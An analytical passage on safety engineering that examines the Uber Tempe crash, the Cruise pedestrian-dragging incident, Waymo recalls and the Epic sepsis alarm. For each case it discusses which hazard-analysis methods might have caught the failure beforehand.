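According to Help Net Security's *Audits for AI systems that keep changing*, specification TS 104 008 from the European standards body ETSI replaces occasional reviews with recurring measurements and automatically collected evidence. This suits models that change often. On the truck, such monitoring could flag every disagreement between the sensors, but if both missed the same person, there would be no disagreement to flag.

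### Tempe, 2018: a pedestrian without a history

On 18 March 2018, a test car operated by Uber's Advanced Technologies Group killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. According to the accident report by the NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, the car's sensors detected her 5.6 s before the impact, from about 350 feet (107 m) away, and the car recorded no sensor or system failure. But the software switched several times between classifying her as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle.

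Each time the classification switched, the software discarded the record of the pedestrian's earlier positions. It then treated her as a new object that was standing still or travelling along the neighbouring lane. It did not predict that she would be fully in the car's path until 1.2 s before the impact. The error in the predicted path was therefore more decisive than the error in the class. If the software had kept her earlier positions, it could have recognised that she was crossing the road even while it labelled her a bicycle. The software also could not assume that a pedestrian away from a crosswalk intended to cross. Engineers could have found both insufficiencies without understanding what a neural network had learned, because both were design decisions.

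Several safeguards were missing. The software suppressed emergency braking for 1 s to avoid braking for false alarms, and it did not alert the operator during that time. Uber had switched off Volvo's own emergency brake because its radar might have interfered with the test equipment. Five months before the crash, the company had cut the number of operators per car from two to one. The remaining operator was streaming a television show on her phone. According to the NTSB, an attentive operator would have had 2 to 4 s to react.

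Removing the pause alone would probably not have prevented the collision. The software limited the increase in braking to 5 m/s² per second, so braking needed 1.4 s to reach its maximum of 7 m/s². By a rough calculation, the car would still have hit her at more than 30 mph (48 km/h), instead of 39 mph (63 km/h).

A HAZOP of the data flow from classification to path prediction could plausibly have found the main cause of the accident. Applying the guide word "other than" to this flow gives a wrong or changing class, and the analysts would then have asked how that affects the path prediction. STPA would have been the better method for finding that the operator received no feedback when the software stopped itself from braking.

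But the company already had much of the information it needed. Its cars had driven this route about 50,000 times, and it trained its operators to expect jaywalkers. After the crash, operators told investigators that they had occasionally encountered people crossing between junctions. The cars also recorded video of the operators, but supervisors rarely reviewed it. Accident statistics would have been a poor substitute for this information, since ten years of records for this stretch of road listed no injured pedestrians. After the crash, the city counted 66 pedestrians there in a day, though a nearby concert had probably raised the number.

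Uber resumed testing nine months later with software that kept an object's history and allowed for jaywalkers. Uber had also changed the frequency of its radars so that Volvo's emergency braking system could stay enabled.

### San Francisco, 2023: a person under the car

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car from Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. In *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, Koopman (2024) reconstructs the crash from two reports that Cruise commissioned. The Cruise car had tracked the woman for more than half a minute, and its camera recorded the first collision. The car then lost track of her, ordered braking only 0.25 s before the impact and hit her at 18.6 mph (30 km/h). If it had started braking when she entered its lane, about half a second earlier, it would not have touched her.

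The car stopped with the woman underneath. Its software misclassified the collision as a side impact, and a twentieth of a second later the car started moving again to pull over. It dragged her about 20 feet (6 m) at up to 7.7 mph (12 km/h), and stopped because a wheel was slipping, not because it had recognised her. She survived with serious injuries.

Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet* lists three errors from the technical report by the consultancy Exponent. The car incorrectly determined the pedestrian's location, which part of the car had hit her, and its own location. Exponent identified no hardware or software failure, so these were functional insufficiencies. The first two errors occurred partly because the car's body blocked much of the LiDAR's view of her close to the bumper.

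The car lacked a safeguard requiring it to stay where it was after a possible collision with a person until a human had checked. Remote staff connected within 5 s and could tell what had happened, but the car was already moving. Analysts using STPA would have asked when the command "pull over" is unsafe, and could plausibly have identified the case where somebody may be under the car. An FHA could have found the same hazard if it had listed the moments after a collision as a situation to analyse. Designers may have overlooked the hazard because pulling over was supposed to reach a "minimal risk condition". As Koopman explains, this term only means a stable stop and does not guarantee the lowest risk.

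Cruise employees called the idea of tracking a pedestrian through such a collision "unrealistic" and an "insane hypothetical". Koopman answers that at least some human drivers would have braked or swerved. The employees have a point that few teams would have written down this exact sequence, but a person can end up under a vehicle after any collision, with or without another car. A rule against moving off after a collision would have covered all these cases.

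The accident also shows how field data can fail to reach those who need them. According to a report by the law firm Quinn Emanuel, which Cruise (2024) filed with a California regulator, more than 100 employees knew about the dragging before the company met officials the next day. Cruise intended to show officials the dragging on video rather than describe it, and its representatives did not mention it. In three meetings, a poor internet connection probably kept officials from seeing the video properly. California suspended Cruise's driverless permit three weeks later. The lawyers expressly left the assessment of the cars' safety to engineers.

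### Recalls of driverless-car software

In May 2025, the robotaxi company Waymo recalled the software of about 1,200 cars because the cars could hit chains, gates and similar barriers. In such a recall, the company updates the software and the cars usually stay in service. The software missed or misjudged obstacles, but it is unclear from the recall whether the error began in the detection, the map or the planning. CV-HAZOP could plausibly have helped, because applying the guide word "less" to an object's size leads analysts to consider thin obstacles such as chains. The cars lacked a check that would stop them for any obstacle across their path, however the software classified it.

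Waymo's recall of December 2025 covered about 3,000 cars that could drive past school buses while children were getting on or off. In one filmed case, the car stopped and then drove around the front of the bus. In STPA, this is a control action that ends too soon. The missing constraint was to remain stopped until the bus had switched off its red lights and folded in its stop sign. The public documents do not trace the error to a particular model or dataset.

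Much of the evidence came from outside Waymo. The school district in Austin, Texas, counted about 20 violations in roughly the first three months of the school year, and reported more after the company updated its software. Such counts can test whether a repair works. If violations had been occurring about three times every two weeks and traffic stayed the same, there would be only a 5% chance of seeing none in the two weeks after an ineffective update. Federal accident investigators opened their own inquiry in January 2026.

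### A sepsis alarm during the pandemic

In April 2020, the University of Michigan's hospital switched off an alarm for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to an infection. The alarm's model, supplied by the software company Epic, had begun to raise too many false alarms. Doctors attributed this to the pandemic, which had changed the mix of patients. The model had not changed, so this was drift in the operating conditions. Analysts using the guide word "drift" in a HAZOP could have identified a simple safeguard: a limit, set in advance, on the number of alarms per patient.

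The model's more dangerous error was missing sepsis cases. In 2021, researchers at the hospital published a test of the model on about 28,000 patients from before the pandemic. It had missed two thirds of the sepsis cases while raising an alarm in 18% of all hospital stays. Staff notice false alarms because they have to respond to them, but a missed case looks like any other patient until somebody compares the alarms with the diagnoses. The hospital would have found the misses if it had tested the model on its own records before introducing the alarm. No hazard analysis could have measured the miss rate, but an FHA would have given the hospital a reason to measure it.

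### Hindsight and the missing training data

A method deserves credit for identifying a hazard only if analysts using it before the accident would have recorded the hazard and rated it high enough for somebody to act. This is hard to judge afterwards, because a missing entry that seems obvious after the accident would have been one of hundreds in the hazard record before it. The Tempe case meets this standard best, because the company already knew of the triggering condition and was training its operators for jaywalking pedestrians. The claim that STPA would have found the Cruise hazard is weaker, since it depends on somebody thinking of a person under the car. A fairer test would be to give the original design documents to analysts who do not know about the accident. Accident reports are also a biased sample, because a hazard that somebody found in time rarely leads to a public investigation.

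These cases also provide little evidence about whether flaws in the training data caused the errors. The NTSB attributes the misclassification in Tempe to the general difficulty of identifying objects and does not establish whether the training data contained enough examples of people pushing bicycles. The public version of Exponent's report on the Cruise accident is redacted, and recall notices mostly describe a behaviour and its remedy. Readers therefore cannot judge from these documents whether a data FMEA would have prevented any of the errors. Manufacturers could find out by retraining with the images they suspect were missing, but only if they had kept the training data, labels and settings of the released version.
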